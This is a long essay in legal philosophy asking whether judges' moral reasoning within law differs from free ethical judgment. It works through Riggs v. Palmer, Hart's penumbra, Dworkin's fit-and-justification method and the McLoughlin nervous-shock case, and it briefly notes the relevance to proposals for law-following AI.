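# Moral Judgment Inside Legal Interpretation and Free Ethical Judgment: How Different Are They?

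## The question and the ideas it rests on

Judges often have to answer moral questions to say what the law is. Lawyers generally hold that statutes, past decisions and the limits of the judge's office keep those answers from being merely the judge's own opinion of right and wrong. Legal philosophers have long disputed whether these constraints do that, and since the 1960s much of the debate has focused on one New York inheritance case, *Riggs v. Palmer*.

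### A murderer's inheritance

In 1880 Francis Palmer, an elderly farmer, made a will that left fairly small gifts to his two daughters and the rest of his estate to his grandson Elmer. Two years later Elmer, who was sixteen and afraid of losing the inheritance, poisoned his grandfather. The Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer* recounts that a jury convicted Elmer of second-degree murder and that he went free after four years. The daughters sued to keep the estate from him. They lost twice in the lower courts, but in 1889 New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, ruled for them, with two of its seven judges dissenting.

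A statute is a law that a legislature enacts in a fixed form of words, and the words here were against the daughters. The section on revoking wills dates from 1829, and its wording was unchanged when Lewis (1940), in *In Re the Probate of the Will of Tremain*, printed it for the same court. Apart from some listed exceptions, "No will in writing" shall "be revoked, or altered, otherwise than by" a later will or other writing of the testator (the person whose will it is), executed with the same formalities. The only other way is for the testator, or someone acting at his direction, to burn, tear, cancel, obliterate or destroy the will "with the intent and for the purpose of revoking the same." Francis had done none of this. Elmer's lawyers pointed out that no other clause in the inheritance statutes expressly barred a murderer from taking his victim's property.

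Judge Robert Earl, who wrote the majority opinion in the New York Court of Appeals' *Riggs v. Palmer*, conceded that the statutes, "if literally construed," gave the property to the murderer. He then offered two reasons not to read them literally. One was that the lawmakers could never have intended this result. To find their intention, Earl borrowed a method from an old commentator, in which the judge imagines asking the lawmaker whether he meant to cover the case, and adopts the answer the lawmaker would have given as "an upright and reasonable man." This method relies less on history than it seems to, because the lawmaker is assumed to be upright and much of the answer therefore comes from the judge's own idea of uprightness.

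Earl also relied on a principle. "No one shall be permitted to profit by his own fraud," he wrote, or to take advantage of his own wrong, or to acquire property by his own crime. He called these maxims part of the common law, the body of law that courts build up through their decisions, and held that they can control the effect of both statutes and wills. He had some authority for this, since three years earlier the United States Supreme Court had held that a man who insures another's life and then murders him cannot collect on the policy. But Earl also asked "what law, human or divine," would let Elmer enjoy the fruits of his crime, and that question has little to do with the 1829 text.

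Judge John Gray, dissenting, admitted that he would have liked to agree. But he thought the matter did not "lie within the domain of conscience," because the legislature had laid down exactly how a person may make, alter and revoke a will and had left the courts no room to add to the list. Yet Gray also gave moral reasons. He argued that disinheriting Elmer would mean writing a new will for Francis, in favour of people he might not have chosen, and would add to the punishment that the criminal law had already imposed. Waldron (2025), in *Back to Principles*, observes that the dissent also rests on a principle, the authority of enacted law, and that a lawyer can make this principle as appealing as Earl's. Both sides therefore argued about what was right while saying that they were only stating existing law.

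### Precedent, hard cases and the edge of a rule

*Riggs* then became a precedent, a past decision that later courts must either follow or distinguish by showing that the new case differs in some way that matters. In a recent New York case, for example, a man criminally responsible for his mother-in-law's death stood to receive her estate indirectly, through his wife, who had since died. Elmer had claimed directly under a will, so the court had to decide whether the principle also covered indirect inheritance. The court traced the principle back to *Riggs* and ruled that the man could not inherit, as the New York Appellate Digest reports in *Husband, Criminally Responsible for the Death of His Mother-in-Law, Could Not Inherit*.

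A New York decision does not bind courts in other states, and several of them interpreted similar statutes the opposite way. The court in *In Re Tyler's Estate* described two examples. A Kansas court let a husband who had killed his wife inherit from her because the statute made no exception. In North Carolina, a widow convicted as an accessory to her husband's murder kept her dower, a widow's legal share in her husband's land.

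Lawyers call a case hard when the accepted rules do not clearly settle it. The best-known account of why hard cases arise comes from the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is much less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart thought general words have a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases." Judges apply the rule in the core but must use discretion in the penumbra, choosing an outcome because the law does not determine one. Brink, in the American Philosophical Association's *APA Newsletter on Philosophy and Law* (2015), describes this power as quasi-legislative, since the judge makes a little new law and such decisions fill the gaps over time.

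Hart was a legal positivist, meaning he held that what counts as law depends on social facts, such as enactment, and not necessarily on moral merit. Positivists disagree about whether a legal system can make moral merit a condition of legality. Joseph Raz held that it cannot, while "inclusive" positivists hold that it can. According to *Hart on Judicial Interpretation*, a set of teaching notes from Pomona College, Hart wanted to separate the question of whether something is the law from the question of whether it is morally good law. On this view, a judge may still reason morally in the penumbra, but a judge who does so is deciding what the law shall be.

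But *Riggs* does not fall in the penumbra of any word, since nobody doubted that Francis had left a written will and had never revoked it. The American legal theorist Lon Fuller raised a similar difficulty for Hart's park example. In Fuller's case, retold in Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), some patriots want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is plainly a vehicle, yet it seems odd to say that the rule clearly forbids the memorial. Waldron similarly argues that the case of Elmer's inheritance was easy as far as the law went, and that the principle about wrongdoing, or the discomfort behind it, made it hard. If that is right, a judge's moral sense may help determine which cases count as hard, before any question arises of how to fill a gap.

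### Dworkin's early reply

Ronald Dworkin, the American philosopher who became Hart's chief critic, made *Riggs* the basis of his first attack, *The Model of Rules* (1967), which argued that law contains principles as well as rules. A rule attaches a definite consequence to a definite condition, such as a fine for driving above 55 miles an hour, and it either applies or does not. A principle has weight in favour of a result, and it remains law even when another principle outweighs it. No legislature enacts it, and it has no official wording. Dworkin's second example was *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors*, in which a New Jersey court made a car seller pay for injuries from a defective car, although the buyer had signed a contract limiting the manufacturer's liability to replacing the parts. The court relied on principles about fair dealing and dangerous products. If such principles bind judges,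 the law still guides a judge when no rule settles the case.

Dworkin also distinguished weak and strong senses of "discretion." People have discretion in a weak sense when the standards that bind them take judgment to apply, or when nobody has the authority to overturn their decision. If a lieutenant orders a sergeant to pick his five most experienced men for a patrol, it may be hard to say who they are, but the sergeant can get it wrong. People have discretion in the strong sense when the person giving them authority has set no standard for the decision, as when the lieutenant tells the sergeant to pick any five men he likes. The sergeant can still choose stupidly or out of spite, but no choice of five men would disobey the order.

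Everyone agrees that judges have weak discretion. Dworkin thought positivists were committed to saying that judges also have strong discretion wherever the rules don't settle a case, and he rejected that view. In Elmer's case, if the maxim about wrongdoing already bound the court, he never had a right to the farm. But if Earl had strong discretion, the court took the farm from Elmer under a law it made after the event.

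This reply drew objections at once. Christie (1968), in *The Model of Principles*, attacked the whole division into rules and principles. Two later difficulties concern constraint. Brink points out that principles have borderline cases too, since even someone who accepts the principles in *Henningsen* can dispute whether the contract really exploited the buyer. Pomona College's *Dworkin on Hart* notes that it is hard to see what principle could settle whether a rickshaw is a vehicle.

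Brink replies on Dworkin's behalf that disagreement does not show that there is no right answer. A decades-old statute on "toxic" substances covers whatever is in fact toxic, whatever its drafters believed, and later courts can correct earlier courts' mistakes about what is toxic. That seems right for chemistry. The same reasoning applies to "unfair" or "profit from his own wrong" only if there are moral facts for judges to find, and even then a judge who looks for them is doing moral inquiry. The reply therefore better supports the claim that hard cases have right answers than the claim that finding those answers differs from ordinary moral thought. Shapiro, surveying the debate, also warns that Dworkin's 1967 critique "differs dramatically" from his 1986 one. By 1986, Dworkin was asking judges to test a reading of the law for both fit (how far it accounts for existing statutes and decisions)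 and justification (how good it makes the law look).

### Two kinds of judgment, four tests

Legally constrained judgment is moral judgment that a decider makes to say what the law requires, within bounds set by statutes, precedents and the limits of the decider's office. Free ethical judgment is an agent's own view of what is right, all things considered, with no duty to respect past official decisions as such. A free agent may still care a great deal about those decisions, for instance because people have relied on them, but does not give them weight simply because officials made them.

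The comparison matters for artificial intelligence because some people propose law as the standard for AI systems to follow, partly because applying the law seems to require less contestable moral judgment than applying ethics. These proposals for law-following AI call for agents designed to refuse to obey illegal orders or use illegal means. They lose part of their appeal if legally constrained judgment is no different from free ethical judgment.

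The two kinds of judgment could differ in four ways, and each gives a test.

- *Results*: whether they lead to different decisions. Earl's reading of the law took the farm from Elmer, as most people's moral sense would have done, while Gray's would have let him keep it.
- *Admitted reasons*: whether the law shuts out considerations that a free agent could weigh. A free agent could ask whether four years was enough for a murder, and Gray held that a court deciding an inheritance could not.
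- *Checkability*: how well other people can verify the judgment. Anyone can read the statutes and confirm that no clause disinherits murderers, but no document records how heavily Earl's maxim weighs against them.
- *Readiness to act against one's own moral view*: whether the decider will reach a result that he or she finds morally wrong. Gray felt the pull of conscience and voted for the murderer.

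Two judges may agree on the result when only one of them has reasons that could be defended as law. The reasons a court gives can also differ from the reasons that moved it, and *Riggs* may be an example. Meyer (2024), in *The Great Murdering-Heir Case*, argues that the majority could not bear to see Elmer both free so soon and rich from his crime, and chose its principles to justify the result it wanted. The opinions never mention his release. Meyer also notes that most state courts and leading scholars rejected the decision for about thirty years, and that in 1896 the same New York court dealt with such heirs through its equity powers instead, which let a court order a fair remedy where strict legal rules would not. The hostile reception is good evidence that Earl's maxim did not plainly control statutes in 1889. Meyer's account of the judges' motives is more speculative, and he offers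 it as a hypothesis. If he is right, the case that Dworkin took as a model of judges bound by principle was much closer to free ethical judgment, with the legal reasons added afterwards.

The last test has to ask about the decider's view of the dispute itself, here whether Elmer should have the farm, and leave open whether deference to the legislature is a moral position too. In 1887 the lower court, the New York Supreme Court in *Preston v. Palmer*, suggested that the case might prompt lawmakers to bar murderers from inheriting. But since the legislature had not imposed that bar, the judges wrote, "we cannot declare it." They may have thought it wrong that Elmer should have the farm. If they also thought it right, all things considered, for judges to leave such changes to a legislature, they acted on their moral view after all.

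## Fit and justification in Dworkin's account of judging

In 1967 Dworkin argued that principles bind judges, but he did not explain how a judge identifies the principles a legal system contains or how much weight each one has. He worked out an answer in the article *Hard Cases* (1975), the essay *Natural Law Revisited* (1982) and the book *Law's Empire* (1986). He thought a judge in a hard case should look for the best moral justification of existing law and use it to decide the new dispute. The judge's moral views then matter a great deal, but the judge has to apply them to law that other people have made.

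### Hercules and his method

Dworkin imagined a judge, Hercules, to show what a complete justification would involve. Hercules has superhuman powers, so he can look for one scheme of principles that justifies the constitution, every statute and every precedent. Dworkin accepts that real judges can do only part of this. They try to justify the decisions closest to the case before them, such as earlier rulings on car accidents, while remembering that a wider search might undermine their conclusion.

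The method runs roughly as follows.

1. The judge collects the statutes and decisions that bear on the dispute and lists the principles that might explain them.
2. The judge drops any principle that accounts for too little of this material. The least fit that a principle must have is the threshold of fit.
3. The judge tests the remaining principles against neighbouring areas of law and drops those that fail there.
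4. If the survivors favour different sides, the judge picks the one that makes the law look best as political morality.

Dworkin described the procedure in different ways. Solum (2010), in *The Unity of Interpretation*, reads *Hard Cases* as a two-step method for disputes that no settled rule decides. The judge first finds the rules that fit the legal record, and stops there if only one fits or if all of them favour the same side. Otherwise the judge asks which has the best moral justification. In *Law's Empire*, Hercules uses one method for both easy and hard cases. Solum thinks that justification alone now determines the choice of reading, and that fit only identifies the material to be justified. If so, even the plain meaning of a clear text must give way when it conflicts with the best justification of the law as a whole. Earl could have used such a method in *Riggs*, though Gray would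 probably have objected that it lets judges rewrite the statute.

Solum admits that his account of *Hard Cases* may be controversial. In *The Debate That Never Was*, Stavropoulos quotes a passage from *Hard Cases* that is hard to reconcile with a clean division into two steps. In it, Dworkin calls institutional history "an ingredient of" a judge's political judgment, not an outside constraint on it, because what people are entitled to depends partly on what their institutions have done.

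Applying the test of fit also takes judgment. A judge has to decide how many past decisions a principle may leave unexplained, whether recent decisions count for more than old ones, and whether a principle must match the reasons earlier judges gave or only the results they reached. Dworkin gives the example of an economic theory that the point of accident law is to reduce the overall cost of accidents. Two judges might both find this theory politically appealing, yet one might reject it because he or she thinks fit requires support in earlier judges' opinions and finds none there. Other disagreements are moral. If one judge thinks pedestrians should look out for speeding cars, and another thinks they may expect drivers to obey the law, the two will read the accident cases differently even if they agree about fit.

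### The chain novel

Dworkin compared judges continuing the law to a group of novelists writing one book together. The first novelist writes an opening chapter, and each of the others adds a chapter to those already written, trying to make the whole the best single novel it can be.

Suppose a novelist some way down the chain receives the opening of Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. Scrooge could be evil by nature or a good man corrupted by a money-driven society. If the account of his early life rules out natural wickedness, the novelist must read him as corrupted. If both readings fit the text equally well, the novelist picks the one that makes the better book, and that choice will probably depend on whether the novelist thinks people like Scrooge are born bad.

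The choice is harder when the reading the novelist finds truer to human nature fits the text slightly less well, so that some incidents in the earlier chapters have to be treated as mistakes. The novelist then has to ask whether the greater insight makes the book better overall despite the additional mistakes.

Dworkin argues that judges are in a similar position, except that they aim for the best law politically rather than the best book. They also face a similar limit. Someone who thinks philosophical novels are greater than detective stories still cannot read an Agatha Christie mystery as a philosophical novel about death, because too much of the plot would be incidental to that theme.

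The literary critic Stanley Fish attacked the chain-novel analogy, and Waldron (2019), in *The Rise and Decline of Integrity*, raises a different doubt about it. He complains that lawyers who borrow the image seldom ask why the law should resemble a chain novel and not a collection of short stories. The novelists are instructed to continue one story, but judges need a reason to accept such a duty.

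### Mrs McLoughlin's claim

Dworkin's fullest worked example in *Law's Empire* is a real English case. On 19 October 1973, a car carrying Thomas McLoughlin and three of his children collided with a lorry in Suffolk. His wife was at home two miles away. About an hour later, a motorist told her about the accident and took her to the hospital. There she learned that her youngest daughter was dead and saw her husband and two other children injured, some of them still covered in dirt and oil. She sued the lorry drivers and owners, because she said the experience had caused her severe shock, depression and a change of personality.

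The trial judge ruled against her because he thought nobody could reasonably have foreseen her injury. The Court of Appeal also ruled against her, although its judges thought the injury was foreseeable. One held that policy considerations barred the claim, and another held that careless drivers owe a duty only to people on or near the road.

She then appealed to the House of Lords, at that time Britain's highest court. In *McLoughlin v O'Brian* (1982), Lord Wilberforce listed what earlier cases had settled. A person could claim for "nervous shock" without suffering any impact or fearing for their own safety. The shock could come from an injury to a spouse or child, and a rescuer at a serious accident had also recovered damages. But no English claimant had recovered damages for an accident to a relative that happened out of sight and earshot, except that courts had extended liability somewhat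 to people who came upon the immediate aftermath. In an Australian case of that kind, a mother had run a hundred yards from her house to the scene.

Hercules has to find a principle behind this record. Christie, in *Dworkin's "Empire"*, a critical review from 1987, reproduces the six candidates that Dworkin gives him:

- *Physical injury only*: people have a moral right to compensation for physical injury and for nothing else.
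- *At the scene*: people also have a right to compensation for emotional injury, provided that they suffer it at the scene of the accident.
- *Lowest cost*: people should receive compensation for emotional injury when a practice of paying it in their circumstances would reduce the overall cost of accidents or otherwise make the community richer in the long run.
- *Direct consequence*: people have a right to compensation for any injury that results directly from carelessness, however unforeseeable it was.
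- *Foreseeable injury*: people have a right to compensation for physical or emotional injury that the careless person could reasonably have foreseen.
- *Foreseeable injury with a limit*: the same right holds except where it would impose ruinous burdens out of proportion to the careless person's moral fault.

*Physical injury only* fails the test of fit at once, because English courts had been awarding damages for nervous shock for decades. *At the scene* fits far better and comes close to describing the English decisions on Wilberforce's list. Dworkin still rejects it on grounds of justification, because it draws an arbitrary line and states no principle of justice.

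*Lowest cost* also fails the test of justification. Dworkin holds that courts should decide on grounds of principle, meaning the rights of individuals, and leave policy, the pursuit of collective goals, to legislatures. He treats the cost reading, at least in its plainest form, as an appeal to policy. He also denies that people have a moral duty to maximise the community's wealth, which rules out the most obvious way of recasting the reading as a principle.

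Hercules rejects *direct consequence* when he widens his search. In *Law's Empire* Dworkin supposes that Hercules will find courts elsewhere in accident law refusing compensation for physical injuries that nobody could have foreseen. That leaves foreseeable injury, with or without the limit. To choose between these two versions, Hercules looks at cases where careless professional advice causes financial loss, because the sums can be enormous. If foreseeability alone determined liability, an accountant would be liable for every foreseeable loss. Christie points out that the leading English case on careless statements placed restrictions on liability that did not apply to car makers, and that later decisions limited claims for financial loss further. This part of the law seems to fit the version with a limit better, though neither version matches it closely.

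If both readings still pass, Hercules must decide by political morality whether it is fairer for the victim to bear the whole of a huge loss or for someone to pay it after a moment's carelessness. Christie notes that Dworkin is diffident about this choice, although he had once claimed that nearly every case has a single right answer. Christie also cannot see how a limit on ruinous burdens differs from what most people call policy. Dworkin can partly reply that the limit concerns what is fair to one careless person, while the cost reading concerns everyone's wealth. But a judge who fears a flood of lawsuits could probably describe that worry as a concern about either fairness or wealth, so the distinction may exclude fewer reasons than Dworkin hoped.

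Mrs McLoughlin won. Bailey, in *The relevance of defences to accident liability in nervous shock cases*, says the ruling made liability depend on foresight of shock, unless other considerations rule out a duty of care. The judges disagreed about what those considerations could be. Lord Scarman and Lord Bridge resisted the argument that her success would open the floodgates. Lord Edmund-Davies said the suggestion that courts may never decide cases on grounds of policy was "novel".

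Later courts limited the role of foreseeability. In *Alcock*, which arose from the Hillsborough football stadium disaster, the House of Lords confirmed that foreseeability alone is not enough in this area (Matthews, 2009). Lord Hoffmann later remarked that "the search for principle was called off in Alcock." This is awkward for anyone who thinks Dworkin describes how judges actually behave. Dworkin had presented his method in 1982 as advice to judges and left open whether they follow it, so he could reply that *Alcock* was a mistake. But each such decision also becomes a precedent, which makes it harder for the next Hercules to find a general principle of foreseeability in the case law.

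### Calling past decisions mistakes

No substantive principle will account for every past decision, so Hercules needs a way to set some aside. *Hard Cases* distinguishes two effects that a decision can have. It settles the matters its own terms cover, and it has what Dworkin calls gravitational force, a pull on later cases outside those terms. In a passage that Waldron quotes, Dworkin explains this pull by "the fairness of treating like cases alike." A decision that Hercules classes as a mistake loses its gravitational force but may still settle the matters its terms cover. For instance, he cannot repeal a statute because he thinks it unprincipled, but he can refuse to extend its reasoning to new cases. He may also be able to overrule an unprincipled precedent.

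Without some limit on this power, a judge could call every unwelcome decision a mistake, and fit would be no constraint. *Hard Cases* therefore requires Hercules to show that a justification that treats the decision as a mistake is stronger than one that does not. He can argue that lawyers no longer find the principle behind the decision persuasive and that it is unlikely to produce more decisions like it. He can also argue that the principle is unjust. Other people can check the first argument against the legal record and current professional opinion, but the second again relies on the judge's own morality.

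Dworkin works through a case of this kind in the 1982 essay. Suppose courts have always held that clients may not sue lawyers for negligence, although patients may sue doctors. A judge thinks the rule unjust. Others defend it by arguing that lawyers owe their duties to the court or to justice, so holding them to a duty of care towards clients would be unfair. If the judge accepts that principle as part of the law, the law is coherent but contains something the judge believes is wrong. Rejecting it makes a whole line of decisions a mistake, implies that earlier judges acted without principle, and treats the lawyer who loses today worse than earlier lawyers. The judge must decide which flaw is greater.

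Dworkin asks judges to choose a way of weighing precedents that they could defend as a matter of principle, rather than one that merely suits the result they want today. He doesn't think lawyers share convictions from which everyone could deduce the answer, and he concedes that his requirement leaves "much room for deception, including self-deception." *Riggs* would be an example if Meyer is right about how the majority reached its decision.

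But a judge's power to find mistakes in past decisions is limited. If courts have always ruled for the makers of defective products, a judge who believes in strong consumers' rights cannot find those rights in the decisions, because that would make the whole history one of cynicism and inconsistency. The judge then reaches a result that he or she would otherwise oppose. Dworkin adds that it is partly misleading to call this acting against one's convictions, since the judge also believes that the law should be coherent.

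Hercules has more freedom with statutes than one might expect. He treats the legislature as an earlier author in the chain, with special powers, and reads a statute in the way that makes the whole story best. Dworkin's example is a 1978 decision in which the United States Supreme Court applied the Endangered Species Act to stop a nearly finished dam and save a small fish, the snail darter. Dworkin thought the decision wrong. In his view, Hercules should consider public opinion about conservation at the time of the decision, not when Congress passed the Act. Dworkin also imagines a legislator who voted for the Act and believed that it should stop this very dam, and he argues that a court could treat that belief as a mistake within her wider convictions. Christie calls his reasons for setting aside clear legislative intent "pure sophistry." The objection is strong as far as intentions go, because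 if a legislator's opinion about the exact case does not count, it is hard to see which of her opinions would. Hercules is still bound by the words that Congress enacted, though he has considerable freedom to decide what they require.

### A pass mark or a continuing weight

A threshold of fit suggests that once a principle accounts for enough past decisions, only its moral appeal matters. But fit could still matter beyond the threshold, so that every decision a principle fails to explain weighs against its moral appeal.

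The outcome of a case can depend on whether fit is only a threshold or keeps counting once the threshold is met. Suppose courts have decided ten claims for emotional injury. A narrow principle, which compensates only people who were themselves in physical danger, fits nine of the decisions, and the principle of foreseeability fits seven. A judge who scores moral merit out of ten gives the narrow principle six and foreseeability seven. If the threshold is six decisions, both principles meet it, foreseeability wins on merit, and someone in Mrs McLoughlin's position, two miles from the danger, can recover. If the judge instead adds the scores for fit and merit, the narrow principle wins by fifteen to fourteen and that person cannot recover.

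Let *F* be a principle's score for fit and *M* its score for moral merit. On the pass-mark version, the judge picks the principle with the highest *M* among those whose *F* reaches the mark. On the other version, the judge picks the principle with the highest total of *F* + *wM*, where *w* is the weight of morality relative to fit. With a *w* of three, foreseeability wins again, by twenty-eight to twenty-seven. The answer can therefore depend on *w*, which the past decisions do not determine. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dworkin, selections from Law's Empire* (2012) define fit partly by how many decisions a reading must treat as mistakes, but leave open how a judge should balance fit against justification.

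Among principles that meet the pass mark, fit constrains judges more if it continues to count, as it does under simple addition. But the pass mark is the stricter constraint on principles that fall short of it. Suppose one principle explains only five of the ten decisions but scores a perfect ten for merit, and its rival explains nine and scores four. The pass mark excludes the first principle however good it is, while simple addition selects it by fifteen to thirteen.

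Dworkin would not have welcomed putting numbers on fit and justification, but in 1982 he did consider whether fit is a threshold or a continuing weight. He called the threshold a rule of thumb that spares judges from making fine and perhaps arbitrary comparisons between readings that both fit fairly well. He warned against treating it as more than that, because a reading that is far better morally may deserve a less demanding test of fit. Judges must ultimately decide which reading gives the more attractive picture of the legal past overall. In *Law's Empire* he adds that any misfit still counts against a reading that has met the threshold. His considered view is therefore closer to treating fit as a continuing weight, with the threshold as a shortcut.

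This makes the judge's work harder to check. Other lawyers can count the decisions that a reading leaves unexplained, and they could enforce a fixed threshold for fit if they agreed on one. But they cannot easily tell whether a judge has given those decisions enough weight or has relaxed the test because the moral case was overwhelming. Critics also dispute whether a judge can measure fit independently of morality, or whether fit can guide a decision in a case unlike any before it.

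### Why past decisions should count

Solum asks why a judge who sees a better principle should give any weight to worse past decisions. The law surely contains substantial moral mistakes, he argues, so the morality that best justifies it will be second-best. Even someone who thinks judges must obey clear law could say that they should use the best morality in hard cases. A consequentialist, for example, might tell the judge to choose whatever has the best results. Solum thinks Dworkin could reply that the best morality requires judges to follow the principles behind existing law, but that *Law's Empire* lacks the comprehensive moral theory he would need to prove this.

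Dworkin's argument starts from the fact that courts use force. Everyone in a political community is exposed to demands that others can have the state enforce. According to Stavropoulos, Dworkin thinks that this power respects everyone's equal dignity only if the government uses it in ways that are consistent in principle with its other actions. A litigant can then complain not only about a bad result, but also that the state has relied on one principle against them and a contrary one for somebody else.

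Dworkin's ideal of integrity requires the state to act on "a single, coherent set of principles" even when its citizens disagree about justice. He argues for it by asking why people object to "checkerboard" laws, which compromise on a question of principle by treating like people differently. Suppose half the voters think abortion is murder and the other half think it is a woman's right. A legislature might forbid it to women born in even years and allow it to women born in odd years. Almost nobody would accept that as a sensible compromise, although people accept arbitrary lines in other matters, such as which side of a street they may park on.

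Dworkin concludes from the objection that people must care about integrity as well as fairness and justice. If fairness means giving each group a share of influence, it does not explain the objection, since both groups get something. In Dworkin's view, justice does not explain it either, because someone who thinks every ban on abortion unjust should prefer a law that lets half of women have abortions to one that lets none. Integrity does explain it, because the state treats women differently on grounds that it could not defend to them by any principle it accepts.

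His other example concerns strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product without proof of carelessness. A law might impose it on car makers but not on makers of washing machines. Christie replies that there could be good reasons for this distinction. Cars may be more dangerous, or carelessness in making them harder to prove, and American courts once applied strict liability to food and cosmetics but not to other goods. These examples do not justify the abortion law, because the year of birth has no bearing on that dispute. But they show that lawyers cannot recognise a checkerboard law by its form alone. They first have to decide whether the people or products it treats differently are relevantly alike, which is often a moral question.

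Dworkin does not treat integrity as absolute. A legislature may sometimes pass a partial law because it is better than none, but doing so regularly would undermine the legislature's legitimacy. Integrity also concerns the standards a community enforces now, and does not require consistency with every earlier stage of the law. This helps explain how Hercules can drop an old line of decisions that no longer belongs with the rest.

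*Law's Empire* adds a long argument about community. As Waldron reconstructs it, the state may rightfully use force only where citizens have obligations to one another as members of a genuine community, and members of such a community work out new obligations from the principles behind past decisions. Waldron admires the idea but finds gaps in the argument, and notes that Dworkin hardly returned to it, even when he later came to treat law as a branch of morality. Above all, Waldron finds no explanation of why equality requires people to honor past decisions they think mistaken, since a judge could instead adopt a better principle and apply it scrupulously to everyone from then on.

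Waldron suggests that respect for past decisions reconciles people who disagree about justice. Each side wins some political battles and loses others. If the winners treat their opponents' earlier victories as part of a law that belongs to everyone, the losers can live with defeat more easily. This gives a judge a moral reason to respect decisions that he or she would have voted against. This reason seems strongest where the decisions came out of a shared political life, and Waldron calls the account incomplete.

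The reason is much weaker in a deeply unjust state. Dyzenhaus (2022), in *Dworkin and Unjust Law*, argues that under Dworkin's earlier theory, judges seem to have a legal duty to apply a repugnant ideology in hard cases if that ideology best explains the state's law. Dworkin came to reject the view of law's authority that had this consequence. In *Law's Empire* he separates what the law is from what a judge should do about it. Integrity might oblige an American judge before the Civil War to recognise as valid law the Fugitive Slave Act, which required the return of people who had escaped slavery. The judge would still have to decide whether to enforce it, to lie and say it was not the law, or to resign.

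## Whether fit is independent of the interpreter's own morals

Applying Dworkin's test of fit takes judgment. If that judgment comes from the judge's own morality, it is hard to see how fit could keep that morality in check. The objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A constraint on a person's views must be something the person can identify without relying on those views.
2. A judge's opinion of how well a principle fits the law depends on the judge's moral views.
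3. Fit therefore does not constrain the judge's moral views.

The first premise is convincing if it concerns only the view being tested. Suppose a judge thinks that people who suffer nervous shock deserve damages, and calls every decision that denied them damages a mistake for that reason. Those decisions then can't count against the judge's view. But the premise is too strong if it means that the judge may use no moral views at all. Someone who has promised to look after a friend's dog may need moral judgment to decide whether that includes paying for an operation, but the promise still rules out leaving the dog alone for a week.

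The second premise is true of some judgments about fit and barely true of others. In *McLoughlin*, even a judge who thought the earlier awards for nervous shock foolish would have to agree that a rule allowing compensation only for physical injury could not explain them. It takes more moral judgment to say whether a mother who drives two miles to a hospital is relevantly like one who runs a hundred yards to the scene of an accident.

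The results of past cases are also compatible with many different principles. A rule that named everyone who had ever won would fit the record perfectly. Lawyers would reject it because a list of names justifies nothing, which is a judgment about what a good justification looks like. So lawyers need some help from morality to select a principle, though they need little to find that the record counts against one. That much dependence is not enough to establish the conclusion, but critics of Dworkin have offered several arguments that go further.

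### Fish on the first and last novelists

Fish attacked the chain novel analogy in *Working on the Chain Gang* (1982). Dworkin had said that every novelist but the first must interpret what came before, which suggests that later novelists have less freedom. Levinson (1984) argues that the same is true in law, where judges in a mature legal system, whatever freedom the earliest judges had, must look for the solution that earlier decisions call for.

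Fish thought Dworkin was wrong about both the first and the last novelist in the chain. The first already works with an idea of what a novel is and what would count as starting one, and so is not free in the way Dworkin supposed. The last is no more tightly bound, because the earlier chapters constrain her only through her reading of them. No science of interpretation would let an observer predict that reading, and her chapter may go somewhere none of the earlier novelists expected. On Fish's view, the account of Scrooge's early life rules out his being naturally wicked only for readers who already assume that childhood scenes are there to explain the adult.

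The television series *Dallas*, which supplies the title of Legal Planet's *Dworkin Does Dallas* (2013), went further than any of Dworkin's novelists. Its writers had killed off a leading character and later wanted him back, so they revealed that the whole season since his death had been his wife's dream. This left every scene of that season unchanged but meant that its events had never happened in the story. Nothing in the earlier episodes could prevent this, and if anything could have, it was the writers' sense of what an audience would tolerate.

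Fish located constraint in much the same place. Cornell (1993), in *Transformations*, quotes his view that interpreters work under a "tacit awareness of what is possible and not possible to do" in their enterprise. Lawyers learn this from their training and from one another. A judge cannot get other lawyers to treat a precedent as irrelevant just by finding it wicked. Fish's argument therefore weakens the idea that a text constrains by itself, but it does not show that each judge's own morals determine what fits. Lawyers as a group may still share a moral outlook that their sense of what fits reflects.

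Cornell agrees with Fish that each new writer in the chain can change how people understand the story's direction so far. But she thinks he later treated professional practice as a closed world that its members could not criticise. People can sensibly say "I am right and everyone else is wrong", and sometimes the others come to agree. The change in *Riggs*'s reputation is a fair example. Professional opinion may restrain a judge today without determining what lawyers will think fits the law in thirty years.

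### Two convictions in one mind

Dworkin denied ever claiming the kind of objectivity Fish was attacking. According to Levinson, Dworkin regarded the whole issue of objectivity as "a kind of fake." He wanted to separate interpretation from invention, not to claim that two novelists given the same chapters would write the same next one. He complained that Fish could not make this distinction or say why one interpretation is better than another.

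*Law's Empire* separates an interpreter's convictions about how closely a reading must fit the record from convictions about what would make the record attractive. Dworkin says the two must be independent, since otherwise the convictions about fit could not constrain the others and the interpreter could not tell interpretation from invention. He thus accepts a modest version of the objection's first premise. He also concedes that convictions about fit are political, so when fit limits justice, one kind of political conviction is limiting another.

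A judge may believe that a widow should receive damages, and also that a court should not disregard twenty consistent decisions. She did not derive either belief from the other, and she may find, with regret, that they conflict. Her convictions about fit can therefore check her convictions about justice, contrary to the claim that they never could.

An interpreter's convictions about fit may not be a reliable check on her convictions about justice, because she holds both and can revise either. If she relaxes her standard of fit in a case she cares about, she may have a good reason or she may simply want the result, and she may not know which. Dworkin also allows the test of fit to be relaxed for a morally superior reading. This makes the two kinds of conviction less independent than his argument requires, because a strong enough belief about justice can weaken the test it has to pass.

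Westmoreland (1991), in *Dworkin and Legal Pragmatism*, argues that the test of fit disappears in cases about constitutional rights because fit is "in thrall to justice." When fundamental rights are at stake, Hercules does not consider himself bound by what the people who wrote a clause thought it covered, by the courts' settled interpretations of it, or by the public's moral beliefs about the matter. Westmoreland cannot see what else could give Hercules grounds to find that a just reading fails to fit.

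His evidence includes *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the United States Supreme Court struck down limits on bakers' working hours. The decision rested on a broad freedom to use one's property and labour as one likes, and a judge could cite every statute and ruling that protected property or liberty in support of that principle. Justice Stephen Field had constructed a similar principle in an 1877 dissent against the regulation of grain and freight monopolies, and Westmoreland finds Field's language strikingly like that of two justices who supported abortion rights in *Roe v. Wade*. If one style of argument can support both laissez-faire economics and abortion rights, fit gives a judge little basis for choosing between them.

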